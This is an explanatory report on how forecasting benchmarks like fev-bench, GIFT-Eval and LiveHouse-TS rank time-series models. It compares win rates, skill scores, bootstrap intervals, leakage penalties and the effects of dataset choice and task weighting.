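Let $E_{rj}$ be the error of model $j$ on task $r$, with $R$ tasks and $M$ models. To compare models $j$ and $k$, let $w_r$ be 1 if model $j$ has the lower error on task $r$, ½ if the two errors are equal and 0 if model $k$ has the lower error. The pairwise win rate is the average of these values over the tasks:

$$W_{jk} = \frac{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_R}{R}$$

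The average win rate is the mean of this over all the other models:

$$W_j = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{k\neq j}W_{jk}$$

The skill score compares the model's errors with those of the baseline, $\beta$:

$$S_j = 1-\left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\text{clip}\left(\frac{E_{rj}}{E_{r\beta}};\ 0.01,\ 100\right)\right)^{1/R}$$

A skill score of 40% means that the model's errors are 40% smaller than the baseline's in the geometric mean. A score of zero means that the model matches the baseline, and a negative score means that it does worse. The clip function limits each error ratio to between 0.01 and 100.

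Shchur and colleagues use the geometric mean because it is less sensitive to outliers than the arithmetic mean and because the choice of baseline does not affect the ranking. If a model's error is 0.6 times the baseline's on 99 tasks and 100 times the baseline's on one, the arithmetic mean of the ratios is 1.59, which makes the model look much worse than the baseline. The geometric mean is 0.63, which gives a skill score of 37%, compared with 40% without the bad task. Clipping limits the effect of even larger errors. Without it, a ratio of one million on that task would lower the skill score to 31% (own calculations).

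Without clipping, the choice of baseline does not affect the ranking by skill score. The logarithm of $1-S_j$ is then the average log error of model $j$ minus that of the baseline, which is the same for every model. The baseline also cancels when two models are compared. Chronos-2 has a skill score of 47.3% and TiRex 42.6%, so the ratio of their errors is 52.7 to 57.4, and Chronos-2's errors are about 8% smaller (own calculation). The 4.7-point gap between the scores understates this improvement because it is relative to the baseline's errors, not TiRex's. Clipping can break these relationships, but only on tasks where a ratio goes beyond the limits.

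The table shows most of the 21 models. The average ranks were calculated for this report from the win rates. The last two columns give the number of tasks on which the benchmark replaced the model's result.

| Model | Average win rate (%) | Average rank | Skill score (%) | Leaked tasks | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4 | 2.7 | 47.3 | 0 | 0 |
| TiRex | 83.3 | 4.3 | 42.6 | 1 | 0 |
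| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6 | 5.1 | 42.2 | 10 | 0 |
| FlowState | 73.3 | 6.3 | 39.9 | 8 | 0 |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4 | 6.5 | 40.8 | 8 | 0 |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7 | 7.1 | 41.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 67.4 | 7.5 | 39.3 | 28 | 0 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 67.0 | 7.6 | 38.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5 | 11.9 | 20.7 | 0 | 4 |
| CatBoost | 34.4 | 14.1 | 23.0 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoETS | 33.0 | 14.4 | −26.8 | 0 | 3 |
| LightGBM | 31.8 | 14.6 | 21.0 | 0 | 0 |
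| Seasonal Naive | 19.6 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drift | 10.1 | 19.0 | −45.8 | 0 | 0 |

The eight pretrained models in the table have higher win rates and skill scores than every other method. Chronos-2 ranks first on both measures by a clear margin. Chronos-2 and the benchmark come from the same company and share several authors, but the tasks, code and raw results are public.

### Where the two summaries disagree

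AutoETS is an automated form of exponential smoothing, a classical method that gives recent values more weight. LightGBM is a machine-learning method based on decision trees. AutoETS has a slightly higher win rate than LightGBM (33.0% against 31.8%) but a much lower skill score (−26.8% against 21.0%). The geometric mean of its errors is about 1.6 times LightGBM's (own calculation).

A few very bad forecasts are enough to produce such a gap. Suppose the ratio of a model's error to the baseline's was 0.79 (LightGBM's average) on 90 tasks and reached the clipping limit of 100 on the other ten. The model's skill score would be −28%, close to that of AutoETS (own calculation). In the win rate, each of those ten results would count the same as a narrow last place.

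AutoETS has a skill score of 2.3% with MASE, so its middle forecasts are about as good as the baseline's. Most of the damage probably comes from the other quantiles, which describe its uncertainty. Under MASE, the two summaries also agree, since LightGBM leads on both, with a win rate of 49.4% against 33.1%. That makes LightGBM the better choice for someone who needs only a single number for each date. AutoETS is also a poor choice when reliable uncertainty ranges matter, despite its win rate when all quantiles are scored.

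TabPFN-TS, which adapts a model for tabular data to forecasting, ranks sixth by win rate but fourth by skill score, ahead of FlowState and Toto-1.0. This is probably because it can use covariates whose future values are known, such as planned promotions, while those two models ignore all covariates. On the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, Shchur and colleagues measured a skill score of 42.5% for TabPFN-TS with covariates and 34.1% without them.

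*$t_0$* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), a report on a newer family of forecasting models, lists the skill scores of all three models on those 42 tasks. The models' scores on the other 58 follow from the overall results (own calculation).

| Model | 42 tasks with changing covariates (%) | Other 58 tasks (%) | All 100 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-TS | 42.5 | 40.7 | 41.5 |
| FlowState | 36.7 | 42.1 | 39.9 |
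| Toto-1.0 | 35.2 | 44.5 | 40.8 |

TabPFN-TS is worse than the other two models on the 58 tasks, but its large gains on some of the 42 make up for that in the skill score. The win rate doesn't reflect the size of those gains. Of the three models, TabPFN-TS is the best choice for a retailer with a promotions calendar, and Toto-1.0 is the best choice for someone with only past values. The overall score depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark includes.

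### Average ranks and Elo ratings

Many benchmarks report average ranks or Elo ratings instead of win rates. Shchur and colleagues prove that all three put the models in the same order if every model has a result on every task.

For average rank, the proof takes one task at a time. Suppose $L$ models have a lower error than model $j$ and $T$ models tie with it. Its rank is $1+L+T/2$, where ties share the average of their places. It beats the remaining $M-1-L-T$ models and gets half a win for each tie, so its share of wins on the task is

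$$\frac{M-1-L-T+\frac{T}{2}}{M-1} = 1-\frac{L+\frac{T}{2}}{M-1} = 1-\frac{\text{rank}-1}{M-1}$$

The same relationship holds between the average win rate and the average rank over all tasks. With 21 models, each place in average rank corresponds to 5 percentage points of win rate. The two summaries contain the same information, but a win rate stays between 0 and 100% regardless of the number of models, and it can also be used for a single pair of models.

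Elo ratings come from chess and are widely used for chatbots, where people vote on pairs of answers. The underlying statistical model, called Bradley-Terry, gives each model $j$ a strength $\theta_j$ and assumes that it beats model $k$ with probability

$$\sigma(\theta_j-\theta_k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\theta_k)}}$$

The usual way to estimate the strengths, maximum likelihood, chooses the values that make the observed results most probable. At those values, every model's expected wins equal its actual wins:

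$$\sum_{m\neq j}\sigma(\theta_j-\theta_m) = \sum_{m\neq j}W_{jm} = (M-1)W_j$$

Suppose that model $j$ has a higher strength than model $k$. Then $j$ has a higher expected win rate than $k$ against every third model, and its expected win rate against $k$ is above one half. The left side is therefore larger for $j$ than for $k$, so $j$ has the higher average win rate. The converse also holds, so Elo ratings and average win rates rank the models identically here, and both ignore the size of the differences.

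The proof fails when results are missing, because models then face different opponents. Suppose model A ran only on tasks 1 to 10, model C ran only on tasks 11 to 20, and model B ran on all 20. A beat B on 6 of the 10 tasks they shared, and B beat C on 9 of the 10 they shared. B has a higher win rate than A, 65% (13 of 20) against 60%, and a better average rank, 1.35 against 1.4. But Bradley-Terry ranks A first, because A won most of its comparisons with B, and B's wins over C only lower the estimate of C's strength.

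Bradley-Terry gives a more sensible result in this example, but that result depends on the assumption that A would have done just as well on the ten tasks it missed. Average rank has another problem when the number of models varies between tasks, because finishing second out of two counts the same as finishing second out of 21. Skill scores also become hard to compare, since leaving out tasks where the baseline is hard to beat could raise a model's score.

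### Failed and leaked results

To avoid these problems, fev-bench fills in every missing result. A model that crashes or takes longer than six hours on a task gets Seasonal Naive's error. The statistical ensemble and AutoARIMA, another classical method, each failed on four tasks. AutoETS and the neural network DeepAR each failed on three, and TabPFN-TS failed on one.

The penalty is heavier for good models than for bad ones. TabPFN-TS failed on one task, which lowered its skill score by about 0.3 points, assuming it would otherwise have done as well on that task as on the rest (own calculation). The rule may have raised or lowered the skill score of AutoETS, depending on whether its forecasts on the three failed tasks would have been among its very bad ones or would have beaten Seasonal Naive.

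Leakage is a different problem. All the benchmark's datasets are public, and some are in the pretrained models' training data, so on those datasets the models would not be forecasting unseen series. Developers must report every task for which they trained on any part of the dataset at the same frequency, even if they used only the earlier part of each series. PyPI's *fev* page shows that the benchmark's software has a field for this in every result. On these tasks, the benchmark replaces the model's error with that of Chronos-Bolt, the best univariate model without any overlap when the benchmark came out.

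This rule replaces Moirai-2.0's results with Chronos-Bolt's on 28 of the 100 tasks. Moirai-2.0's skill score is only 0.4 points above Chronos-Bolt's, partly because the two are automatically tied on those tasks. On the other 72, Moirai-2.0's errors are about 1% smaller (own calculation).

Meyer and colleagues' own model, t0-alpha, had eight leaked tasks. They report a skill score of 42.2% under the rule and 42.9% with the model's own forecasts, so its errors on those tasks were about 14% smaller than Chronos-Bolt's (own calculation). Some of that advantage may come from having seen the data and some from t0-alpha being a better model, and the rule removes both.

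Developers can avoid the penalty by training without the benchmark's data. NX-AI's *TiRex-2-fevbench* is a version of TiRex-2 trained on datasets that do not overlap with fev-bench. Meyer and colleagues point out that this makes TiRex-2's results on different benchmarks harder to compare, since they come from different sets of weights. For t0-beta, the successor to t0-alpha, Meyer and colleagues instead excluded the benchmark's datasets from the training data from the start.

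The rule has two weaknesses. It relies on developers to report overlaps honestly and completely, because outsiders have no reliable way to detect them. It also treats the same data at a different frequency as new. Developers who train a model on hourly Texas electricity data do not have to declare the daily version, even though each daily value is calculated from the hourly ones.

### Reweighting the tasks and dropping the leaked ones

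Shchur and colleagues checked whether the leakage rule affects the ranking by excluding Moirai-2.0, which had too many leaked tasks, and then dropping the ten tasks that were leaked for at least one remaining model. The order of the remaining models in their comparison did not change by either win rate or skill score, but the gap between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 narrowed from 3.4 to 2.0 points of win rate and from 0.4 to 0.1 points of skill. The rule had slightly favoured TiRex because it replaced TimesFM-2.5's results on all ten tasks and TiRex's on only one.

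They also changed the task weights. Energy has 26 tasks and nature has 5, so energy counts for about five times as much in an ordinary average. In the domain-balanced version, all seven domains have equal weight, so one nature task counts as much as about five energy tasks. In the frequency-balanced version, six frequency groups have equal weight, ranging from tasks with data every few minutes to quarterly and yearly ones.

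Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 rank first, second and third by both win rate and skill score under all three sets of weights. Further down, some close pairs change places. With frequency balancing, for instance, TabPFN-TS moves above Toto-1.0 by win rate (70.6% against 69.1%), and the statistical ensemble moves above TFT, a neural network trained on each task (52.7% against 45.5%). The ensemble's improvement is large enough to matter to someone who mostly forecasts monthly or yearly data, since this weighting suits such data better.

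### Reading the bootstrap intervals

In addition to these checks of a few specific changes to the benchmark, Shchur and colleagues use a paired bootstrap, which redraws the tasks at random 1,000 times, to put a 95% interval on each pairwise win rate and skill score. If the interval for $W_{jk}$ lies entirely above 50%, model $j$'s advantage over model $k$ does not depend on a lucky selection of tasks. For a pairwise skill score, the threshold is zero.

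With 100 independent tasks, the interval around a 50% win rate extends about 10 points in each direction, so a model has to win about 60 tasks to show a clear difference from its rival (own calculation). Meyer and colleagues found intervals of about this width on GIFT-Eval, another forecasting benchmark, which has 97 tasks. Their t0-alpha beat TiRex on 51% of the tasks, with an interval from 40% to 61%, so either model could be better. It beat one of the Toto-2.0 models on only 33%, with an interval from 24% to 42%, so that Toto-2.0 model is clearly ahead.

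The intervals for win rates and skill scores can lead to different conclusions. Meyer and colleagues ran t0-alpha with and without covariates on the 30 fev-bench tasks for which future covariates are known. The covariates raised its skill score by 6.3 points (interval 2.2 to 10.9), but they helped on only 19 of the 30 tasks, a win rate with an interval of about 46% to 81% (own calculation). The average benefit is well supported because some gains were very large, including a 51% cut in the loss on German electricity prices, but it is less certain that covariates help on most tasks of this kind.

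In fev-bench, the intervals separate Chronos-2 from all the other models. The paper *Chronos-2* (2026) includes intervals for each model's own score, but this separation would be hard to see from those.

| Model | Skill score (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.3 | 42.9 to 52.2 |
| TiRex | 42.6 | 38.1 to 47.5 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 42.3 | 37.9 to 47.4 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 38.9 | 34.2 to 44.1 |

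Even the intervals of Chronos-2 and Chronos-Bolt overlap, yet a Wilcoxon test on the paired differences between the two gives a p-value below $10^{-14}$ after correction for multiple comparisons. The separate intervals are wide because some tasks leave much more room for improvement over Seasonal Naive than others. When a resampled task list includes many tasks with more room for improvement, all the models' scores rise together. A paired comparison removes this shared variation, which is why Shchur and colleagues publish intervals only for pairs of models.

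The fev-bench results show no clear winner between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. The difference in skill scores amounts to less than 1% of the error (own calculation), and other results from the benchmark are mixed. With MASE, TiRex has the higher win rate (77.0% against 76.1%) and TimesFM-2.5 the higher skill score (30.2% against 30.0%). The same split appears with SQL on fev-bench-mini, a selection of 20 tasks for quick tests. The order of the two models in the main table is therefore close to arbitrary, and someone choosing between them could reasonably decide based on speed, since TiRex is several times faster.

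### What the intervals leave out

The bootstrap treats the 100 tasks as independent, but many share a source. Fifteen come from BOOMLET, a collection of monitoring data from computer systems. Six use British COVID-19 figures, six use sales and transactions from the Ecuadorian retailer Favorita, and four are hourly, daily, weekly and monthly versions of the same Texas electricity data. By this report's count, the 100 tasks come from about 36 sources.

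If a model does well on one BOOMLET task, it will probably do well on the others. In the extreme case, all tasks from one source would have the same winner. The 100 tasks would then count as only about 20 independent ones, and the interval for two evenly matched models would extend 22 points on either side of 50% instead of 10. A model would need to win about 70 tasks instead of 60 to be clearly ahead (own calculations). The actual width of the interval is somewhere between these two cases. Resampling whole sources instead of single tasks would give a better estimate, and the published results are detailed enough to do this.

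The intervals also do not adjust for the number of comparisons. The 21 models form 210 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about ten pairs would still appear separated by chance. This matters little for Chronos-2, which is ahead of every other model, but a single narrow separation further down the table is weak evidence that one model is better.

For most pretrained models, repeating the forecasts changes the scores almost not at all. *TimeRSI* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a skill score of 48.98% for its own run of Google's TimesFM 3.0, compared with 48.99% on the public leaderboard. Models trained separately on each task, such as DeepAR, vary more from run to run. The intervals already include some of that variation, because it adds to the differences between tasks. They don't include variation from the random seed used in pretraining, because that seed affects all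 100 tasks at once. The intervals therefore apply to the released version of Chronos-2, and another version pretrained in the same way with a new seed could be better or worse across the whole benchmark.

The scores also don't measure how much results depend on settings, because each model appears with one configuration. Shchur and colleagues mostly kept the pretrained models' default settings, and they limited the statistical methods to the last 1,000 values of each series to save time. Such choices can matter as much as the choice of model. Liu and colleagues had an AI coding agent write a separate program for each task that prepared the data for TimesFM 3.0 and corrected its forecasts, without changing the model's weights. When the agent could revise its programs after seeing their errors on past data, the skill score rose from 49.0% to 51.2%. When it proposed the same number of programs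 without that feedback, the score fell to 42.8%. This 8.4-point range is wider than the gap in skill score between Chronos-2 and Moirai-2.0.

### Newer models on the leaderboard

Developers continue to submit models to fev-bench. Liu and colleagues copied the public leaderboard on 10 October 2026, when it had 31 visible entries. The table combines the skill scores from that date with win rates that Meyer and colleagues published in September. The win rates cover fewer of the new models.

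| Model | Skill score, October (%) | Average win rate, September (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3.0 | 49.0 | 86.8 |
| ChakraTS | 48.1 | – |
| Chronos-2 | 47.3 | 81.2 |
| Lingjiang2.0 | 47.0 | – |
| t0-beta | 46.7 | 78.8 |
| TiRex-2 | 45.5 | 77.7 |
| Toto 2.0 (2.5 billion parameters) | 44.4 | 77.5 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 43.1 | 61.7 |
| TiRex | 42.6 | 69.8 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 42.2 | 65.9 |

TimesFM 3.0 has replaced Chronos-2 in first place, with errors about 3% smaller (own calculation). This lead is less than half of Chronos-2's earlier lead over TiRex, and neither source gives a paired interval for the top two models, so their order is less certain than the order at the top of the original 21 models. Chronos-2's skill score has not changed, but its win rate has fallen from 91.4% to 81.2% because it is now compared with stronger models.

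A model's rank on the leaderboard also depends on which other models are included. Meyer and colleagues rank t0-beta third among the released models they compare, but it ranks fifth in the October copy of the leaderboard, which includes ChakraTS and Lingjiang2.0. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports sixth place among 29 methods for a general model of tabular data that had no extra training on time series. *Tafsut* (2026) reports eighth place for its own forecasting model among 24 models with freely available weights. Skill scores are easier to compare than these ranks because they all use the same baseline and the same 100 tasks.

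Some of the newer models still rank differently by win rate than by skill score. TabPFN-TS-3 has a slightly higher skill score than the original TiRex but a win rate 8 points lower. Covariates are again the likely explanation, since TabPFN-TS-3 has a skill score of 43.3% on the 42 tasks with changing covariates, compared with 38.7% for TiRex.

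## How the choice of datasets changes forecasting rankings

The reweighting checks and bootstrap in fev-bench use only the datasets already in the benchmark, so they cannot show how the models would rank on other datasets. This limitation matters even more for papers that introduce a forecasting method, which typically test it on three to six datasets that the researchers picked themselves.

### Picking datasets to make a method look good

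Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much freedom the choice of datasets gives researchers. They ran seven classical methods and six neural networks on 13 datasets that often appear in forecasting papers. They trained the networks on each dataset, so the study has no foundation models. For each subset size, they checked whether each method ranked first or in the top three on at least one subset of the datasets. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets out of 13 (own calculation).

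Depending on which three datasets were chosen, 54% of the methods could be presented as the best and 92% as one of the top three. With four datasets, the shares were 46% and 77%. For any fixed set of datasets, only one method (8%) can be first and only three (23%) can be in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as the best by about 40%, but 77% of the methods could still reach the top three.

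Some methods benefit more than others from a favourable choice of datasets. Informer and TCN, two neural networks, ranked anywhere from 1st to 13th on individual datasets. A researcher could present Informer as the best method by choosing up to five datasets, or TCN by choosing six. ETS, the classical exponential smoothing method, tied with the neural network NHITS for the best median rank and had steadier results, though it ranked 12th on one dataset.

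These shares describe the worst case, in which someone searches hundreds of subsets for the most flattering one. A researcher who picks four datasets before seeing any results is much less likely to mislead readers, but readers can't tell which of the two happened. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper on a collection of classification datasets, makes this point and shows how far selection can go. As a demonstration, it proposes deleting the first quarter of every time series before comparing it with others. This is useless across the whole archive, but it beats the baseline on all 20 of the datasets chosen to show it off. A sign test on those 20 wins would give a p-value of about two in a million (own calculation). Significance tests don't guard against this kind of selection because they assume that nobody chose the datasets by their results.

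### How GIFT-Eval turns 23 datasets into 97 tasks

When researchers test a method on a large public benchmark, the benchmark's designers have chosen the datasets. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), built at Salesforce, is one of the most widely used forecasting benchmarks. It has 23 datasets, some of which appear at several frequencies, such as hourly and daily. There are 55 combinations of dataset and frequency, each with a short-horizon task (own calculation). Twenty-one of them also have a medium task and a long task, with horizons 10 and 15 times as long as the short one. A task is included only if the data are long enough for it (*From Tables to Time*, 2025). The total is 55 + 21 + 21 = 97 tasks.

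Aksu and colleagues divide each model's error by that of Seasonal Naive and average the ratios over the 97 tasks. They also rank the models on each task by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and average the ranks. Like the scaled quantile loss in fev-bench, CRPS measures error across a whole range of quantile forecasts. The published average ratios match an arithmetic mean (own calculation), so the choice of baseline can affect the order of the models. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), a newer benchmark built from the same data, uses a geometric mean instead.

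In the original results, PatchTST, a neural network trained separately on each task, had the best average rank, 5.72. Moirai-Large, a foundation model from Salesforce, was second with 5.99. The table breaks down these average ranks, with task counts calculated from the published averages.

| Tasks | Number | PatchTST | Moirai-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 32 | 5.75 | 5.38 |
| Web and cloud computing | 20 | 3.95 | 8.35 |
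| Nature | 15 | 7.27 | 4.13 |
| Transport | 15 | 5.80 | 6.67 |
| Economics and finance | 6 | 6.67 | 3.17 |
| Healthcare | 5 | 8.60 | 8.00 |
| Sales | 4 | 3.25 | 5.25 |
| All tasks weighted equally | 97 | 5.72 | 5.99 |
| All domains weighted equally | 97 | 5.90 | 5.85 |

Moirai-Large leads in four of the seven domains and would lead overall by a tiny margin if every domain had equal weight (own calculation). PatchTST's overall lead depends on the web and cloud tasks, especially six that use data recorded every ten seconds by IT monitoring systems. On those six, PatchTST's average rank is 5.00 and Moirai-Large's is 14.17. Without them, Moirai-Large would have the better average rank, at 5.45 compared with 5.77 for PatchTST (own calculation).

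A third neural network, Crossformer, has the highest win score. It was best on 16 tasks, compared with 12 for Moirai-Large and 10 for PatchTST.

### Why three horizons are not three votes

The six monitoring tasks come from just two datasets, each with a short, a medium and a long horizon. Counting each horizon as a separate task gives these datasets more weight than datasets with only one horizon. Suppose a benchmark has an electricity dataset with three horizons, and a hospital dataset and a sales dataset with one horizon each. If model A wins the three electricity tasks and model B wins the other two, A's pairwise win rate is 60% when every task counts equally, but only 33% when every dataset does.

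Counting related tasks separately also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose model A wins all nine tasks in a benchmark with three datasets and three horizons each. A sign test that treats the tasks as independent gives a p-value of 0.004. But if the model that wins one horizon always wins the other two on the same dataset, there are only three independent results, and the p-value is 0.25.

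Real tasks fall between these extremes. If $n$ tasks come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the average over the tasks is about as precise as an average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tasks. For nine tasks in groups of three, this gives 9 when $\rho$ is 0, 4.5 when it is 0.5, and 3 when it is 1.

The medium and long tasks in GIFT-Eval seem to be closely related. For 16 of the 18 models in the main results, the average ranks on the two sets of tasks differ by one place or less (own calculation). Ranks on short tasks are different. Moirai-Large has a better average rank than PatchTST on short tasks (5.40 against 6.87), but a worse one on medium tasks (6.76 against 4.00) and long tasks (6.76 against 4.43). PatchTST's overall lead therefore comes entirely from the 21 combinations of dataset and frequency that count three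 times.

Using the same data at several frequencies adds to the problem. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) lists seven GIFT-Eval tasks from the Jena weather dataset: three use ten-minute data, three use hourly data and one uses daily data. All seven use the same 366 days of weather, and their test periods overlap at the end of the year. An unusual cold spell in those weeks could affect all seven results.

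Even the clear lead of a Toto-2.0 model over t0-alpha on GIFT-Eval could become uncertain if the analysis accounts for related tasks. In the extreme case, where every one of the 23 datasets has the same number of tasks and a single model wins all the tasks in a dataset, the interval for t0-alpha's 33% win rate would widen from 24%–42% to about 14%–52%, which includes 50% (own calculation).

It makes more sense to average the results within each dataset before combining datasets than to remove the extra horizons, because some users need long forecasts and some models are much better at them than others.

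### LiveHouse-TS and win rates balanced by dataset

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) averages results within datasets. Its benchmark collects public data such as river levels, Bitcoin prices and Wikipedia page views as they appear. Models forecast values that do not exist yet, and the benchmark scores the forecasts once the values arrive. The results so far mostly use 10 of the 17 datasets because the other seven had gaps.

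Some datasets produce new results far more often than others, so a simple count of wins would mostly reflect the busiest ones. For each forecast $r$ that models $i$ and $j$ both made, model $i$ gets half a point for a lower squared error and half a point for a lower CRPS, with ties split. Call this score $s_{ijr}$. The pairwise win rate averages it within each dataset $d$, then over the $D$ datasets:

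$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{R_d}\sum_{r=1}^{R_d}s_{ijr}$$

where $R_d$ is the number of shared forecasts for dataset $d$. If a model wins 54 of 90 comparisons on one dataset and 2 of 10 on another, its win rate is 56% when all 100 count equally but 40% when the datasets do. A pair of models needs at least 30 shared forecasts, from five datasets and seven days, for an official comparison. A model's final score is the average of its win rates against all eligible opponents.

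| Model | Overall | Squared error only | CRPS only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.671 | 0.668 | 0.634 |
| TiRex | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.615 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.609 | 0.680 | – |
| Moirai-2.0 | – | – | 0.546 |

The columns use different sets of opponents, so only the order within each column is meaningful. Chronos-2's overall lead over TiRex is too small to matter. A drop of 0.03 in Chronos-2's win rate on one of the ten datasets would remove it (own calculation). Wen and colleagues say that the ranking does not establish statistical significance.

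Equal weights also do not make the datasets independent. Two of the ten record air temperature in Shanghai, one using data from NASA and the other using data from the weather service Open-Meteo. Four of the full list of 17 track the price of Bitcoin.

Wen and colleagues also report that Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, which lead the foundation models on three static benchmarks, came last in a ranking by CRPS for June 2026, while Moirai-2.0 came first. They conclude that good results on old data may not carry over to real use. However, the underlying scores suggest a problem with the comparison. At a San Francisco weather station, the three models had percentage errors of around 4%, similar to the 3% to 5% of the other five foundation models, yet their CRPS was more than ten times as high. The day-to-day variation in their squared error was also about 27 there, compared with 4 or less for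 the other five. The benchmark most likely scored the two groups on different scales or different days. In the balanced ranking, which compares each pair of models only on forecasts that both made, Chronos-2 ranks first.

The agreement between the static benchmarks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they share some of their data. GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, for instance, both use the Jena weather data and eight other collections.

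### How the error measure changes the order

TimesFM-2.5 leads LiveHouse-TS on squared error and Chronos-2 leads on CRPS, even though the data are largely the same. One reason is that squaring gives large misses more weight. Suppose one model misses by 1, 1, 1 and 5 units, and another misses by 2.2 units each time. The first has the lower average error (2.0 against 2.2), but the second has the lower average squared error (4.84 against 7). CRPS is closer to the plain average, and equals the absolute error when a forecast has no uncertainty. CRPS also penalises models whose uncertainty ranges are too narrow or too wide.

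The measures can also use different parts of a model's forecast. LiveHouse-TS calculates squared error from the mean of the predicted distribution and percentage error from the median. On air pollution in Shanghai, Toto-1.0 has a lower percentage error than Chronos-Bolt (33% against 36%) but twice the root mean squared error (40.7 against 20.4). A few extreme values in Toto-1.0's predicted distributions could explain this, since they would move the mean much more than the median.

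In GIFT-Eval, TFT, a neural network, does better or worse than the Seasonal Naive baseline depending on the measure. Its average percentage error is 12% higher than the baseline's, but its average CRPS is 40% lower, the third-best CRPS in the main table. Percentage errors become very large when the actual value is close to zero, so a few such values can dominate the average.

### Regenerating the test data with ten seeds

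In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a ranking holds when the test data change. They took series from GIFT-Eval and strengthened a feature of each by a random amount, for example by making a trend steeper or a seasonal pattern more variable. They generated the short, medium and long test sets ten times each. They compared seven foundation models and four simple methods on the short sets, but left TiRex-2 out of the medium and long ones because it cannot forecast that far ahead.

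The rankings hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks in two versions and $n$ is the number of models. Two identical rankings of 11 models give a correlation of 1, and swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.991. The average was 0.987 on the short test sets, and the order did not change at all on the medium and long ones. TimesFM 3.0 and Toto 2.0 had the same average error on the short sets (1.29), so some changes of place were to be expected.

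This shows that the random changes have little effect on the ranking, but all ten versions come from the same datasets. Suppose model A leads model B by 5 points on one dataset and 1 point on another, and trails by 3 on a third, so its average lead is 1 point. If a new seed changes each figure by at most 0.2, A stays ahead with every seed, and the rank correlation is always 1. But without the first dataset, B would lead by 1 point. More seeds would not reveal this dependence on the first dataset, because every version includes it.

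In the same study, Toto 2.0's average rank in forecast error worsened from 2.1 on the short test sets to 5.4 on the long ones. Zhang and colleagues also held out groups of related datasets, picked the three best models on the rest, and checked whether the best model on the held-out data was among them. They did this separately for series with different features, such as a strong trend. The top three in the overall ranking included the best model in 138 of 211 cases, or 65%. Three foundation models picked at random would include it at most 50% of the time if six were available, or 43% if seven were (own calculation). An overall ranking is therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist, although the shortlist missed the best model about a third of the time. Rankings based on the relevant feature did only slightly better, with 140 or 145 successes depending on the measure.

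### New data, live data and the limits of leaderboards

Even a well-chosen set of datasets becomes less useful for comparing models once developers train on it. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, cites a 2025 study by Meyer, Kaltenpoth and others, which found that only 6% of the 401 datasets used across 22 foundation models had never been part of any model's training data. Hyndman adds that leakage can also be indirect. A model trained on one series from the COVID-19 pandemic may have an advantage on another series from the same period, even if it wasn't trained on that one.

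One response is to build a benchmark from new data, as Qiao, Pan and others did with TIME, released in 2026. TIME also groups its results by the patterns in the series, such as trend and seasonality, which makes it easier to find a model for a particular kind of data. But its test data are fixed, so future models can train on them, as earlier models did on older benchmarks.

Impermanent, a 2026 benchmark by Garza, Rosillo and others, instead scores models on a continuous stream of new data. This prevents direct leakage, because nobody can train on values that do not exist yet, and it keeps the test from becoming outdated. However, Wen and colleagues list only one dataset from one domain for Impermanent, so a model could lead there because it suits that kind of series. LiveHouse-TS covers more domains, but its results span only a few weeks. In four weekly rankings from July 2026, first place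 by CRPS alternated among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. A live benchmark needs many datasets and a long period to produce a reliable ranking.

Hyndman's main objection to both live and static leaderboards is that a single score across many domains can hide poor results on the series a particular business needs to forecast. He advises testing models on one's own data, forecasting repeatedly from different points in the past, and including well-tuned statistical methods and the cost of running each model in the comparison. The results from GIFT-Eval support him. A company that monitors servers every ten seconds would have done much better with PatchTST than with Moirai-Large, and one that forecasts economic data would probably have done better with Moirai-Large, regardless of which model ranked higher overall.

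## How adding a model changes the order of the others

A ranking can change even when the tasks and all the scores stay the same, because some summaries, such as the average win rate, also depend on which models are in the comparison. The average win rate became a common headline figure through HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a family of leaderboards that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched in November 2022.

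### HELM's mean win rate

HELM's tasks use different measures, such as exact matches for exam questions and word overlap for translations. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) considered averaging these measures, which would be easy to understand, but found it dubious to add up unlike quantities. They instead ranked models by mean win rate, also called average win rate, which gives the same order as average rank. They acknowledged that a model's mean win rate depends on the full set of models and means little in isolation.

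In March 2025, Stanford CRFM switched from mean win rate to mean score with HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard that started with 22 models and five tasks. It gave two reasons: the mean win rate depends on which models are compared, and tiny differences in scores can swap ranks. Averaging was also easier to justify here, because four of the five measures are accuracies and the fifth is a rating from 1 to 10, which can be rescaled to 0 to 1. Two later leaderboards, HELM Long Context (September 2025) and HELM Arabic (December 2025), also report mean scores.

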